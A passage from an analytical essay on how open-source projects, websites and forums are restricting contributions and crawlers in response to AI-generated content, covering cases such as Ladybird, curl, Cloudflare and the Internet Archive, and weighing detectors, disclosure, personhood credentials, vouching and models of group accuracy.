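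Andreas Kling, who leads development of the new web browser Ladybird, is more worried about whom to trust. On June 5, he announced in *Changing How We Develop Ladybird* (Kling, 2026) that only maintainers would now change the code and that the project would close all open public pull requests. "A substantial patch used to imply substantial effort," he wrote, and that effort was decent evidence of good faith. Now anyone can produce such a patch in an afternoon. This resembles Akerlof's used-car market, where buyers can't tell good cars from bad, except that one bad patch could expose every user of the browser to attack.

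Kling also had reasons other than AI. Ladybird was preparing its first test release and wanted fewer people responsible for the code. He also mentioned attackers who had spent a long time earning the trust of other projects to abuse it. They didn't need AI, though it makes the early steps take less effort.

Other projects accept contributions only from outsiders they select. Ghostty, a program for typing commands to a computer, closes pull requests from anyone a maintainer has not vouched for. According to its contributor guide, AI has ended "trust-by-default" by making plausible but poor work too easy to produce. Even people who contributed before the rule have to apply. Codex, OpenAI's AI coding tool, went further in January and now takes pull requests by invitation only. *From Policy Documents to Closing the Gate* (Shigeoka, 2026) reports that one of its maintainers called outside code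 a "bottleneck rather than a force multiplier". OpenAI sells the tools that made such code easy to produce, so dislike of them is very unlikely to be why it closed the project.

Shigeoka also describes Jazzband, a group whose members jointly maintained 84 Python projects. All members could change the code, and in March the group announced that it would shut down because such open access had become untenable amid AI-generated spam. A month earlier, GitHub had added settings that let a project turn off pull requests or accept them only from approved collaborators. Critics complained that GitHub should have filtered out AI-written submissions instead of building barriers.

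The Godot game engine project chose a milder rule. Newcomers, whom Godot (2026) defines as people with three or fewer accepted pull requests, need permission before they submit a new feature or a major rewrite. They can still fix bugs and improve the documentation. Godot's maintainers admit that it had too few reviewers long before AI, and its backlog of pull requests had become a running joke. AI added to the backlog and made reviewing less rewarding. Reviewers put up with tedious work partly because they are teaching someone who may one day review code too, but a newcomer who just pastes their comments into a chatbot doesn't learn from them.

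Kling says many of Ladybird's maintainers started by sending patches to projects they cared about. If a project refuses patches from strangers, people can still read its code, but the project gives up one of its main ways of finding future maintainers.

### A ban that failed

Bevy, another game engine, went in the opposite direction. Its maintainers voted to ban all AI-generated contributions, then dropped the ban because they couldn't enforce it fairly. Reviewers had to decide with very little evidence whether a person had used AI, and a wrong guess either way hurt the community. The ban also saved them no time. Bevy's *AI Policy* concludes that "what we were punishing was disclosure, not use", since anyone who didn't disclose their AI use got past the ban.

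Contributors to Bevy may now use AI for code if they disclose it and can explain every line. They may not use it to write documentation or to talk to other people. The project still accepts pull requests from strangers.

Bevy's experience helps explain why other projects used such blunt rules. A maintainer usually can't prove that AI wrote a piece of code, but can see at once whether the sender is on an approved list. A rule that shuts out everyone else is easy to enforce and involves no accusations, but careful strangers lose access along with careless ones.

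### From bad reports to too many good ones

curl is the most useful case because its maintainers kept publishing figures as AI tools improved. It is a free program for transferring data, used in phones, cars and televisions. From 2019 the project paid people who found security flaws in it. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, writes in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that this led to 87 confirmed flaws and cost a little over $100,000. The share of reports that turned out to be real flaws fell from more than 15 percent in earlier years to less than 5 percent in 2025.

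Three or four people check each report, and each spends perhaps half an hour on it, sometimes much longer. At the low end, that is an hour and a half of work per report. The team therefore spends ten hours checking reports for each real flaw it finds if 15 percent of reports are real, and 30 hours if 5 percent are.

The curl project stopped paying for reports on January 31, 2026, but anyone could still send one. Stenberg blamed AI and people who argued endlessly for bogus findings in the hope of money. At that point, similar programs for other open-source projects had not seen a meaningful rise in reports.

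By April the bad reports had almost disappeared. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that 15 to 16 percent of reports again described real flaws, although nearly all reports now involved AI. Reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. With twice as many reports and three times the share of real flaws, there were about six times as many flaws to fix.

Ending the payments may have put off people who were after easy money. But in a poll that Stenberg says was informal, maintainers of more than 20 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, reported the same trend. Better AI tools therefore probably explain more of the trend than the end of payments does.

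The good reports were harder to handle than the bad ones, because a maintainer can dismiss nonsense but has to fix a real flaw, work out how serious it is and write a public warning. In his posts from this period, including *ignore the slop*, Stenberg describes getting more than one report a day and says his wife had begun to worry about his working hours. He adds that nobody can responsibly ignore a real flaw just because AI found it.

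The team then stopped taking any reports for a month. *curl summer of bliss* (2026) gave the dates in advance, from July 1 to August 3. One person emailed Stenberg privately anyway, and he ignored the message. Afterwards, in *What the bliss taught us* (2026), he wrote that the break was possibly the "best project decision in a long while". The maintainers had caught up on work that the reports had pushed aside, and several other projects had taken time off too. He did not yet know whether attackers had used the month to exploit flaws that nobody could report.

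The curl project kept accepting reports, without paying for them, while most were junk, then stopped for a month once many were good. Filtering out every bad report would not have prevented the July closure. So even if AI posts become reliably useful, a community may still restrict who can write because it has too few people to read them.

Of the closures in 2025 and 2026, those of software projects are the best evidence that AI-written submissions can cause a closure. The people who made the decisions gave that as their reason, and most of them use AI and had no scraping to complain about. It is less clear how far this evidence applies to forums, because a maintainer has to answer for every line of code the project accepts, whereas a forum's readers can scroll past a bad post. The projects are also famous and announced their closures publicly, so we can't tell from them what share of all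 open-source projects have closed.

### Work that AI could copy

In February 2026 tldraw announced a second closure, this time to readers. According to Willison (2026), it was moving its tests to a private GitHub repository, apparently because an AI project had just rebuilt another company's software in a week. Tests are small programs that check whether software works as it should. Together they describe in detail what the software does, and an AI tool can keep rewriting its own version until it passes them all. tldraw charges businesses to use its software, so a cheap copy would cost it money.

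A researcher with a half-finished proof has a similar reason to keep it private, since a stranger with a good model might finish it first and take the credit. This motive is plausible, and tldraw's decision is an example of it in software, but neither point is evidence that researchers are holding ideas back.

### Refusing crawlers

A website can also close to crawlers because of a setting its owner never touched. More than a fifth of all web domains use Cloudflare, which can block unwanted visitors before they reach a site. In July 2026, Lee and Becker announced in *Your site, your rules* that Cloudflare would change its default settings on September 15. The company sorts AI crawlers by purpose: search, training, and acting for a user who is waiting for an answer. On domains new to Cloudflare, the default would let search crawlers in but block the other two kinds from any page with ads.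 Cloudflare takes an ad as a sign that the owner wants a person to see the page.

The announcement also covered crawlers with more than one purpose, such as Google's main crawler, which Cloudflare classes as collecting pages for both search and training. From September 15, any customer who had chosen to block training would also block that crawler, along with Apple's and Microsoft's, unless they opted out beforehand. The rule would presumably also cover pages with ads on new domains, whose owners might not realize that they were blocking Google's crawler.

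People could still open all these pages, but would eventually stop finding them through Google. Cloudflare hopes to avoid this by pushing companies like Google to run separate crawlers for search and training, so that site owners can accept one and refuse the other. If Google declined, the sites would lose the visitors it sends them. Cloudflare also has a stake in this because it launched a marketplace in 2025 where AI companies pay to crawl sites.

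Lee and Becker complain that search engines used to send readers to a site in return for copying its pages, while AI companies take the text and send almost nobody. Lee and Becker do not mention AI-written text. The site owners they have in mind object to giving their work away, as did the photographers who left Unsplash.

### The Wayback Machine

The Internet Archive has saved copies of web pages since 1996, and anyone can view them through its Wayback Machine. Reddit shut the Archive out in 2025. By April 2026, 241 sites were refusing its crawler, with 23 news organizations involved, including the *New York Times* (Lozo, 2026, *News outlets like NYT and USA Today are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine*). In May, the journalism site Nieman Lab counted more than 340 local news sites in the United States that limited the Archive's access.

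The difference between the two counts doesn't measure growth, although Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) says the number has "soared". The earlier count covers several kinds of site, while the later one covers only local American news. The later count also reflects fairly few decisions, because many of the sites belong to five large companies, and one instruction from head office can block the Archive from dozens of newspapers' sites.

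The publishers are afraid that AI developers blocked from their sites will take their articles from the Archive instead. Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of *The Atlantic*, called the Wayback Machine "an amazing resource" but said that everything in it would end up with AI companies, large and small. Andrew Deck, one of the reporters who broke the story, found that many publishers were acting as a precaution, and none of those he spoke to could name an AI company that had taken their work this way.

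The Internet Archive cites Deck when it calls the publishers' concerns "unfounded", but Deck didn't go that far. Publishers can't easily tell whether a model learned an article from the newspaper's site or from an archived copy, so the lack of proof that models have learned from archived copies is only weak evidence that they haven't. The Archive's precautions are a better argument. It limits how fast anyone can download pages, watches for new patterns of scraping and restricts bulk copying. Mark Graham, who runs the Wayback Machine, calls it "collateral damage" in a conflict between publishers and AI companies.

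Readers can still get today's news from a site that refuses the Archive's crawler, subject to any existing paywall. But if the newspaper later deletes a story, quietly changes it or goes out of business, they won't have an archived copy of the original. B.J. Mendelson, who edits a newsletter in a part of New York State with little local news, relies on archived articles from papers that no longer exist.

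But even before the blocks, the Archive had saved only a small share of the web pages that disappeared, and most were lost for good. It cites a Pew study in which about a quarter of the pages sampled from a ten-year period had vanished, and its own data scientist estimates that it holds about 15 percent of the vanished pages. So out of every 100 pages, about 25 are gone, and the Archive has copies of about four of those. Losing these copies would still matter, because they may be the only ones left.

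### How close these cases come to enclaves

Ghostty and Codex come closest to the enclave prediction, because they only accept contributors who have been vouched for or invited, and they give AI-written work as the reason. Maggie Appleton expected this sort of vetting in 2023. But anyone can read their code and most of the discussion around it. Reddit plans to restrict reading instead, though anyone can register, under any name. The news sites and Cloudflare's customers are reacting to scraping, which Appleton also foresaw, and their pages remain open to people.

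These cases can't show whether people are also moving into real enclaves, because a dozen repairers who start a group chat don't announce it the way companies and software projects announce their closures.

| Case | Kind of closing | Stated cause | Can people still read? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, tests from late 2026 | To readers, in part | Advertising, user experience and scraping | Homepage and pages reached from search or links; the rest may need a free account |
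| tldraw, January 2026 | To new writers | Poor AI-written submissions | Yes, except perhaps its tests |
| Codex, January 2026 | To new writers, except by invitation | Cost of reviewing cheap code | Yes |
| Ghostty, 2026 | To new writers, unless vouched for | Plausible but poor AI-written work | Yes |
| Ladybird, June 2026 | To new writers | Effort no longer shows good faith; security | Yes |
| Godot, 2026 | To newcomers' larger changes | Too few reviewers, and AI adding to the queue | Yes |
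| curl, January 2026 | None, but it stopped paying for reports | Junk reports, many of them AI-written | Yes |
| curl, July 2026 | To all security reports, for a month | Exhaustion from the number of reports | Yes |
| Bevy | None; it dropped a ban on AI | It could not enforce the ban fairly | Yes |
| Cloudflare's defaults, announced for September 2026 | To crawlers | AI companies send few readers back | Yes, but some pages may drop out of search |
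| News sites and the Internet Archive, 2026 | To one archive's crawler | Fear that AI developers will copy the archive | Yes, subject to paywalls, until the page changes or disappears |

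## What can keep open forums usable?

No single defense keeps AI-written junk out of an open forum. Rules and detectors depend on recognizing AI text, which is getting harder. Credentials, vouching and entry fees screen writers but not their posts. The most workable compromise so far is to let anyone read a forum but restrict who can post, although this also turns away strangers with something useful to add.

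### Rules against AI text

Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers and start-up founders, now forbids comments that AI has generated or edited. The thread about the rule, usefulposter's *Don't post generated/AI-edited comments. HN is for conversation between humans*, drew 1,582 comments. The site's moderator, dang, had written in 2025 that generated comments had never been allowed, even long before ChatGPT. But he was reluctant to add the ban to the written guidelines, partly because members were coping well and partly because the problem was changing fast.

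A written rule against AI-generated comments is easy to adopt and settles arguments about whether they are welcome. This rule also covers comments that a person wrote and a model polished, so it is hardest on people who use AI to correct their English. Such rules work mainly on people who are honest or careless, which is why the Bevy game engine project dropped its ban.

Wikipedia's rule relies less on guesswork. In August 2025, editors of the English edition agreed that administrators could delete some AI-written articles without the usual week-long discussion. The rule applies only if the page contains evidence that nobody checked the text, such as citations to books that don't exist or a sentence addressed to the chatbot's user. Anyone can verify such evidence, so careful human writers are unlikely to have their articles deleted by mistake. But the rule doesn't catch AI-written articles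 that cite real sources and contain errors in fluent prose.

Reddit lets people use AI to write posts and comments and leaves stricter rules to each community's moderators, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Slashdot. In the survey by Lloyd and colleagues, some communities banned AI, while others set conditions or required disclosure. Such rules were most common in communities about art and celebrities and less common in those for social support. This is a little surprising, since people in mental health communities are among those who most want a human reply.

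Other large platforms also mostly avoid banning AI-generated content. In *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined the policies of 40 popular social media platforms in spring 2025. Just over two-thirds explained how they treat such content, and most of those applied their existing rules to it or asked for labels. Platforms would usually allow a post that is merely shallow and machine-written.

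### Detectors and false accusations

A forum that uses a detector to enforce a ban on AI-written posts can wrongly accuse many people, even if the detector is fairly accurate. Suppose it catches 90 percent of AI-written posts and wrongly flags 2 percent of human ones. If AI wrote 5 percent of 1,000 posts, the detector flags 45 of the 50 AI posts and 19 of the 950 human ones, so about 30 percent of the flagged posts were written by people. If AI wrote only 1 percent, the detector flags nine AI posts and about 20 human ones, so most of the flagged posts were written by people.

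The most active members are the most likely to be falsely flagged at least once. If the mistakes were independent, someone who writes 100 posts a year would have an 87 percent chance of at least one false flag. They probably aren't independent, because detectors respond to style, so some people would be flagged repeatedly and most never. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) cites studies from 2023 in which leading detectors were often less than 80 percent accurate and worked unevenly across languages. The best commercial detectors have improved a lot since then, but so have the models that generate the text.

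Spammers can also use the detector themselves. If it catches 90 percent of AI text, a spammer can generate about ten drafts for each post and publish the one that passes, which still costs very little. As more spammers do this, the detector catches fewer AI posts but flags just as many human ones, because honest writers don't test their posts this way.

Watermarks, which are hidden patterns in a model's output, could help identify text from models whose makers cooperate. But Adler, Hitzig and colleagues note in *Personhood credentials* (2024) that users of some openly available models can remove the watermarking code. They also point out that a detector is useless against fake accounts that only promote what real people wrote. On a forum, such accounts could vote a post to the top without writing anything.

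Some forum owners trust their own judgment instead. In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, a discussion among users of the forum software Discourse, one owner writes that most AI text is easy to spot by reading it. He recommends suspending any new account that immediately posts some. But his own site is for a small company's internal use, so it is a weak test of his approach, and he wouldn't know about any AI text he had missed. In *Are We All Going Bots**t Crazy?*, Hawk (2026), writing for the company that makes Discourse, is much less confident. Hawk complains that readers have to work out whether a writer is human before they can think about the post, and that "none of the old signals work anymore".

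A detector is safer if it only decides which posts a moderator reads first. In the example with 5 percent AI posts, the moderator would read 64 posts instead of 1,000 and miss five written by AI. Judging an account on many posts together would further reduce false alarms, just as He and Govindan reduced them by pooling pages from the same website. Neither precaution helps much with a newcomer's first post, because the account has no other posts to judge.

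### When writers have a reason to disclose

If writers disclosed their use of AI, nobody would need to guess. But readers tend to trust a text less once they know its writer used AI, so writers have to weigh that loss of trust against the risk of being caught if they don't disclose it.

Suppose a post loses three votes if its writer discloses AI use and eight if the writer is caught hiding it. If the chance of getting caught is 25 percent, hiding loses two votes on average, so the writer does better by not disclosing. Disclosure is the better choice only when the chance is above 37.5 percent. As AI text gets harder to detect, writers therefore have less reason to disclose it.

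This is a simplified version of Wu and colleagues' model of a platform that shares revenue with its creators, as YouTube does. They find that requiring creators to disclose AI use benefits the platform only when AI content is moderately good and saves a moderate amount of effort. If AI content is poor, the requirement mainly discourages people from using AI and does little to improve quality. If it is very good, the label discourages people from publishing good work. As AI improves, the platform's best policy moves from strict enforcement to partial checks and then to no enforcement. Creators as a group lose from disclosure even when the platform gains.

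The model is theoretical and assumes that the platform is run to maximize profit. People on a forum for bereaved parents may want to know who is human even if labels reduce the number of replies.

The forum LessWrong tries to reduce the penalty for disclosing AI use. Writers can put AI text in a labeled section that stays folded until a reader opens it. As long as the post makes sense without that section, they don't have to worry about the section's quality. If the label doesn't lose a post any votes, the writer in the example should disclose even when the chance of getting caught is tiny. The policy suits people who want to share a chatbot transcript from their research, but it doesn't help someone who wants credit for writing the post.

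### Proving that a writer is a person

A personhood credential is a digital proof that an account belongs to a real and unique human, without revealing who it is. Adler and colleagues describe a system that would work roughly as follows:

1. An issuer, such as a government or a private organization, checks that the applicant is a real person who has not already had a credential from it. The check depends on something offline, such as a visit or a passport, because AI can't turn up at an office.
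2. The person stores the credential on a phone or computer, and the issuer keeps as little information about them as possible.
3. When the person joins a forum, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that the person holds a valid credential and has not yet used it on this forum.
4. The forum gives the person a pseudonym that works only there. One way to create it is to put a secret number on the phone and the forum's name through a calculation that is practically impossible to reverse. The same person always gets the same result on a dishwasher forum, so the forum can refuse a second account. On a forum about debt the result is different, and nobody can link the two, even if both forums and the issuer share their records.
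5. The credential expires or requires a new check from time to time, which limits the use of stolen and sold ones.

With one issuer, a spammer who wants 1,000 accounts would need credentials from 1,000 people. Adler and colleagues recommend having several issuers, so that no single issuer can exclude someone from the internet. With five issuers, each person could have up to five credentials, and the spammer would need as few as 200 people. Bans would also work better, because a banned person could no longer return under a new name whenever they liked.

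The system limits how many accounts each person can have, but a verified person can still paste AI text into a forum or let a program run the account. Adler and colleagues accept this, and argue that one deceptive account does much less harm than thousands. That is true of coordinated propaganda but less reassuring for a small repair forum, where one person with a chatbot could post more wrong answers in a day than the regulars can correct, unless the forum also limits posts per account.

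People could also sell or lend their credentials, much as workers already solve bot-blocking puzzles for a fraction of a cent each. Some people could not get a credential at all. About 850 million people have no official identity document, and a hostile government could deny credentials to its critics. Even where credentials are optional, readers might start to dismiss anyone without one.

### World ID and Reddit's checks

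World ID, the best-known system of this kind, scans people's irises with a device called an Orb. World says this lets people prove they are real and unique without revealing their identity. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, co-founded the company behind World ID, so he has a stake both in software that passes for human and in a system for telling people from software.

About 17.9 million people had verified themselves with World ID by April 2026 (Axios, *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services*, 2026). Even if all of them visited Reddit every day, they would make up only 14 percent of its daily users. The partners Axios lists are mostly businesses such as Zoom, Docusign and Tinder, and each decides how strict a check it wants. In July the foundation behind World ID raised another $52 million (Dina, *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human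 infrastructure*, 2026). By October people could download the app in more than 150 countries, but they still had to visit an Orb to prove they were human (EconoTimes, *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*, 2026).

Several governments have stopped the scans. The Record's *Thailand bans World iris scans, orders company to delete data* (2025) reports that Thai regulators objected to World paying people in cryptocurrency for their scans and ordered it to delete 1.2 million of them. Colombia's order to close World's operations there became final in June 2026, according to Marcasur's *Colombia Confirms Definitive Closure*. In a letter that appears in a warning by Spain's data protection agency, AEPD (2026), World says it has since changed its technology and can now verify people without transferring or storing sensitive data. A forum that accepted only World ID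 would exclude people in countries that ban it and people who don't live near an Orb.

Reddit chose a much lighter check. In 2025, after the secret experiment on r/changemyview, its chief executive, Steve Huffman, promised some way to verify that users are human (Social Media Today). On March 25, 2026, the company announced labels for permitted bots and checks on accounts that behave suspiciously (PPC Land). Most users will never be asked to verify. Those who are can use Face ID or a passkey, a login method that usually involves unlocking a device, and Reddit may restrict accounts that fail (Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*). Reddit is considering other methods for later, including World ID. Huffman promises that no method will reveal a user's identity to Reddit, or their Reddit activity to the company doing the check (Help Net Security's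 *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*).

Unlocking a phone shows that somebody is probably there, so Reddit's check makes full automation harder, but one person can still pass it for fifty accounts. It probably would not have stopped the r/changemyview experiment, because a researcher read every AI comment and could have unlocked a phone whenever Reddit asked. A personhood credential would have limited each researcher to an account or two.

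### Vouching

In a vouching system, existing members answer for newcomers. Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the Ghostty terminal program, released a tool called Vouch for this purpose in February 2026. Willison (2026) explains in *Vouch* that people can't contribute to a project that uses the tool until someone has vouched for them. Trusted contributors approve someone with a comment on GitHub, or block them by "denouncing" them. Each project decides who can vouch and what a newcomer has to do first.

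According to the project's description, copied on Ecosyste.ms, the effort of contributing no longer keeps bad contributors away, so projects should state openly whom they trust. Andreas Kling of Ladybird makes the same point about effort. Vouching has an advantage over detectors because a maintainer can vouch for someone who uses AI well. It also needs little money or technology, but it takes members' time. And it favors people who already know somebody, which was Erin Kissane's objection to the dark forest.

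Projects can share their lists, so that someone trusted in one doesn't have to start again in another (It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem*). This helps honest newcomers, but trust becomes less reliable with each further vouch. If each person who vouches is right nine times out of ten, someone one step away has a 90 percent chance of being trustworthy, and someone five steps away has only a 59 percent chance.

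In *Show HN*, rosslazer describes a program that turns the lists into scores by collecting vouches from across GitHub and giving more weight to those from popular projects. The plan is for Vouch to use the scores to approve contributors automatically. An attacker would then need to fool only a few careless maintainers of popular projects to gain access to many other projects. If denunciations counted too, a quarrel with one maintainer might shut someone out of projects they had never contributed to.

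### Fees and delays

Forums can charge an entry fee, so that replacing an account costs money. The discussion site MetaFilter began charging new members $5 in 2004 but left its pages open to all readers. Adler and colleagues object that fees are hardest on people with low incomes and don't stop spam that is profitable enough.

Fees also cost the most per post for people who write least. If joining costs $5, a spammer whose account survives for 50 posts pays ten cents a post, which may be worth it for an advertisement. Somebody who joins only to point out that a dishwasher fix fails on newer machines pays $5 for a single post.

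Delays have a similar weakness. English Wikipedia restricts editing on many protected articles to accounts that are at least four days old and have made at least ten edits. A spammer can register accounts in advance and have a program make the edits, but a passing expert who notices a mistake may never come back to fix it.

### Filters that use AI

Software can also remove or hide bad posts without checking who wrote them. Reddit's AI systems stop about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day, according to Hutchinson's *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views* (2026). That figure doesn't show how much spam gets through, and the incentive to post it is growing. Deccan Chronicle's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) notes that Reddit is among the sources chatbots cite most often, so a marketer who plants a recommendation there may get chatbots to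 repeat it.

A reader could also run a personal filter, as Maggie Appleton imagined in 2023. In the earlier forum with 60 good posts and 100 worthless ones, a filter that hides 90 percent of the worthless posts and 5 percent of the good ones leaves 57 good posts and 10 worthless ones, so reading is clearly worthwhile again. The filter's mistakes also do less harm than a moderator's, because the writer of a wrongly hidden post loses some readers but keeps their account.

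But a model that can recognize a wrong answer about a dishwasher can usually answer the question itself, so the reader may as well ask it directly. Filters should be more useful for posts about personal experience, which a chatbot can't supply, but a filter can't check whether someone actually tried the repair.

Summaries save readers even more time. In the Hacker News thread about banning AI comments, one member suggested a bot that summarizes long discussions, like the one used on a Reddit forum about the chatbot Claude. Another member had found that bot surprisingly useful. But readers who stop at the summary don't vote or reply, and on Stack Overflow even a single vote made people more likely to help others.

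### Open to read, harder to write in

Restrictions on posting at least keep the public record available. Strangers can still find and use the repairer's answer, even if they can't add to it. But the forum loses their corrections, and the best evidence suggests that this loss can be large.

Benjamin Mako Hill and Aaron Shaw studied a mild form of control in *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts* (2021). They followed 136 wikis, sites whose readers can edit the pages, that suddenly began to require an account for editing. The requirement prevented a large share of the bad edits, but most of the edits it prevented were good. Even people who already had accounts contributed less.

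Those wikis made the change before AI could flood them with plausible text. The trade-off depends on how much junk a forum gets. Suppose a control blocks 90 percent of worthless posts and 30 percent of good ones. On a forum with 60 good posts and 100 worthless ones, it leaves 42 good and ten worthless, which may well keep the forum usable. On a forum with 60 good posts and only ten worthless ones, it blocks 18 good posts to remove nine worthless ones. Going by measurements up to 2025, most Reddit communities look more like the second forum.

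Evidence from the AI era is encouraging but weak. The heavily edited Stack Exchange sites and Pixiv, which has stricter rules on AI images, did fairly well, but neither case was a proper test of the controls. AskHistorians shows that a forum can accept answers from anyone and delete the shallow ones, as long as it has enough expert volunteers to read them all. Keeping bad answers out doesn't stop people from asking a chatbot instead, as Stack Overflow found.

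A forum can reduce the loss by restricting only contributions that take a lot of work to check, as Godot does with newcomers' larger changes. A repair forum could let newcomers correct existing answers but have a regular approve the first few answers they write themselves. It would still need to count how many newcomers become regulars. The software projects that introduced such controls in 2026 have not had them long enough for anyone to measure this.

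## Would people know more or less if discussion moved into enclaves?

People may not know less once discussion retreats into enclaves, although that is the last claim in the dark forest story. A dozen careful people can judge a question better than a large forum full of fake accounts. Several such groups can do almost as well as a large forum of real people, but only if they share their conclusions with one another.

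### Condorcet's jury

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved that a majority can be far more reliable than its individual members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that his theorem applies when a group decides between two possible answers by majority vote. Each voter must be right more often than wrong and must judge independently of the others. Their mistakes then tend to cancel out, and the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

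Take the question of whether a certain reset cures a dishwasher fault, and give each person a 60 percent chance of being right. In a group of n people, where n is odd, the majority's chance of being right is the sum, for every k from (n + 1)/2 to n, of

C(n, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of n. This comes to 75 percent for an enclave of 11 and 98 percent for a forum of 101.

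If 20 of the forum's 101 accounts are fakes that all vote for the wrong answer, the right answer still needs 51 votes, but the 81 real members will cast only about 49 for it on average. The forum is then right about a third of the time, which is worse than asking one member at random. The enclave of 11 becomes more accurate than the forum at 12 fakes, when the forum's accuracy falls to about 74 percent.

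A clean enclave is therefore right more often than a badly infested forum, but it still gets one question in four wrong. The majority verdict of nine clean enclaves, each with 11 members, is right 95 percent of the time. Nine is slightly generous, because the infested forum has only enough real members for seven enclaves, whose majority verdict is right 93 percent of the time. Somebody who hears only one enclave's verdict still gets the right answer only 75 percent of the time.

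A small group's accuracy also depends heavily on whom it lets in. One fake member among the 11 lowers the enclave's accuracy from 75 to 63 percent, while one among the 101 lowers the forum's by about one percentage point.

### When people copy one another

Forum members usually read earlier answers before they post, so their judgments aren't independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) say that real voters notoriously violate the independence assumption, and they prove a more modest theorem in which large groups can be wrong but still do better than small ones.

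Braha and de Aguiar (2025), in *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks*, show that copying can make a group's majority much less reliable. In their model, most members keep adopting the view of somebody picked at random from the group, while a few stubborn members never change their minds. With three stubborn members who are right and two who are wrong, an ordinary member is right 60 percent of the time, as before. But by their formula, the majority is right only 69 percent of the time, however large the group gets. With 30 stubborn members who are right and 20 who are wrong, the majority is right 92 percent of the time. A forum of a million people who mostly repeat five sources is therefore much less reliable than its size suggests. It is also easy to attack, because adding one stubborn fake member on the wrong side to a group with five stubborn members leaves the majority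 right only half the time. Adding the same fake to the group with 50 lowers that figure only to about 90 percent.

Copying others can be sensible for the person who does it. In *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), the philosopher Kevin Zollman describes people who each draw three marbles from a bag and announce in turn whether they think it holds more red or more blue. The fourth person draws two blue and one red, but has heard "red" three times and reasonably says "red" too. Everyone after that does the same, so the group never learns what any of them drew. Groups in laboratory experiments make much the same mistake.

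Separate enclaves can help people notice errors. Nine groups that don't hear one another can each make different mistakes, and they will notice that they disagree when they compare verdicts. In a single forum, everyone can end up adopting an early wrong answer.

### Bubbles and echo chambers

In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes two ways a group can lose touch with what others know. In an epistemic bubble, members don't hear some relevant voices, often because nobody thought to include them. In an echo chamber, members have learned to distrust outsiders, so they may hear other voices but dismiss them.

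An enclave that grows by invitation is likely to become a bubble, because people invite people they like, who tend to be similar to them and to know similar things. "Friends make for good parties, but poor information networks," Nguyen writes. Such a network lacks "coverage-reliability," a term he borrows to mean a good chance that relevant news will reach its members.

A group's chance of including someone who knows the answer matters most when few people do, a case the jury theorem leaves out. If one person in 100 has come across a particular fault, an enclave of 11 has about a 10 percent chance of including such a person, and keeping fakes out doesn't improve that chance. A forum of 101 has a 64 percent chance, and a forum of 1,000 is almost certain to include one.

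Bubbles also make people too confident. Nguyen imagines someone who chooses which peers to trust because those peers believe in the Paleo diet, then takes their agreement as evidence for it. A group of repairers that admits only people who share its approach would make the same mistake.

Philosophers disagree about whether an epistemic bubble can ever be good for its members, and *The Myth of the Good Epistemic Bubble* (2022) argues that it can't. By Nguyen's definition, a group that excludes only junk is not a bubble, because it leaves out nothing relevant. But a group that admits only members' friends also excludes strangers with relevant knowledge.

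Nguyen thinks bubbles burst fairly easily, since a member who sees the missing evidence has no reason to reject it, while echo chambers are much harder to escape. Fear of AI could turn a bubble into an echo chamber, because a member who believes that nearly everyone outside is a bot can dismiss any unwelcome post as machine-written. To meet Nguyen's definition of an echo chamber, the group would also have to require members to share some beliefs, which most hobby groups don't do. The suspicion of outsiders is sometimes correct, but it does harm when members stop checking whether a particular outsider is right.

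### Can people learn more by hearing less?

Zollman's best-known result suggests that a community can sometimes do better if its members hear less from one another. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* begins with four medical researchers and a new treatment that is better than the old one. They put the chance that it is better at 33, 49, 51 and 66 percent. Only the last two think it is probably better, so only they test it. There is a 16 percent chance that both get misleading results. If that happens and all four researchers see both results, even the most optimistic researcher's estimate falls to 46 percent, and nobody tests the treatment again. If she had seen only her own result, her estimate would have been 56 percent and she would have run another trial.

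In his simulations of small groups, researchers who saw only the results of their two neighbors in a ring settled on the better treatment more often than researchers who saw everyone's results, but they took much longer.

Later work found that the result holds under much narrower conditions. In Zollman's simulations, the old treatment worked 50 percent of the time and the new one 50.1 percent. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, widened that gap, and in groups of ten the ring's advantage was gone when the new treatment worked 52.5 percent of the time. With 100 researchers and the original gap, full sharing led to the right answer in 99.12 percent of runs and took 20 rounds on average. The ring led to the right answer in every run but took 1,977 rounds.

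That would be a bad trade for someone with a broken dishwasher, but it might suit a few teams working on a rare disease, where data are scarce and a wrong consensus could last for decades. Zollman's 2025 review cites several experiments in which groups of people solved hard search problems better when they shared less. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that researchers could get the same benefit by being more stubborn or demanding more data, without ignoring anyone's results. They also cite a model by Holman and Bruner in which some agents only want to promote their own view, and better-connected groups do better. So if fakes get into enclaves, isolation could make things worse.

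In a ring, unlike in a set of sealed groups, a good result eventually reaches everyone. *Learning, Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments* (2023) similarly concludes that, in a changing world, separate communities with weak links between them can keep enough variety to adapt. The case for small groups in this literature mostly assumes that some information still passes between them.

### Strangers and acquaintances

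Information can only move between private groups through people, mostly acquaintances. *The Strength of Weak Ties* (Granovetter, 1973) explains why close friends are less useful for this. If Ana is close to both Ben and Carla, Ben and Carla probably know each other too, so news from Ana can reach Ben through Carla. If only one tie links two circles, it is therefore almost always a weak one, such as a tie between former colleagues. A rumor that people tell only their close friends keeps reaching people who have already heard it.

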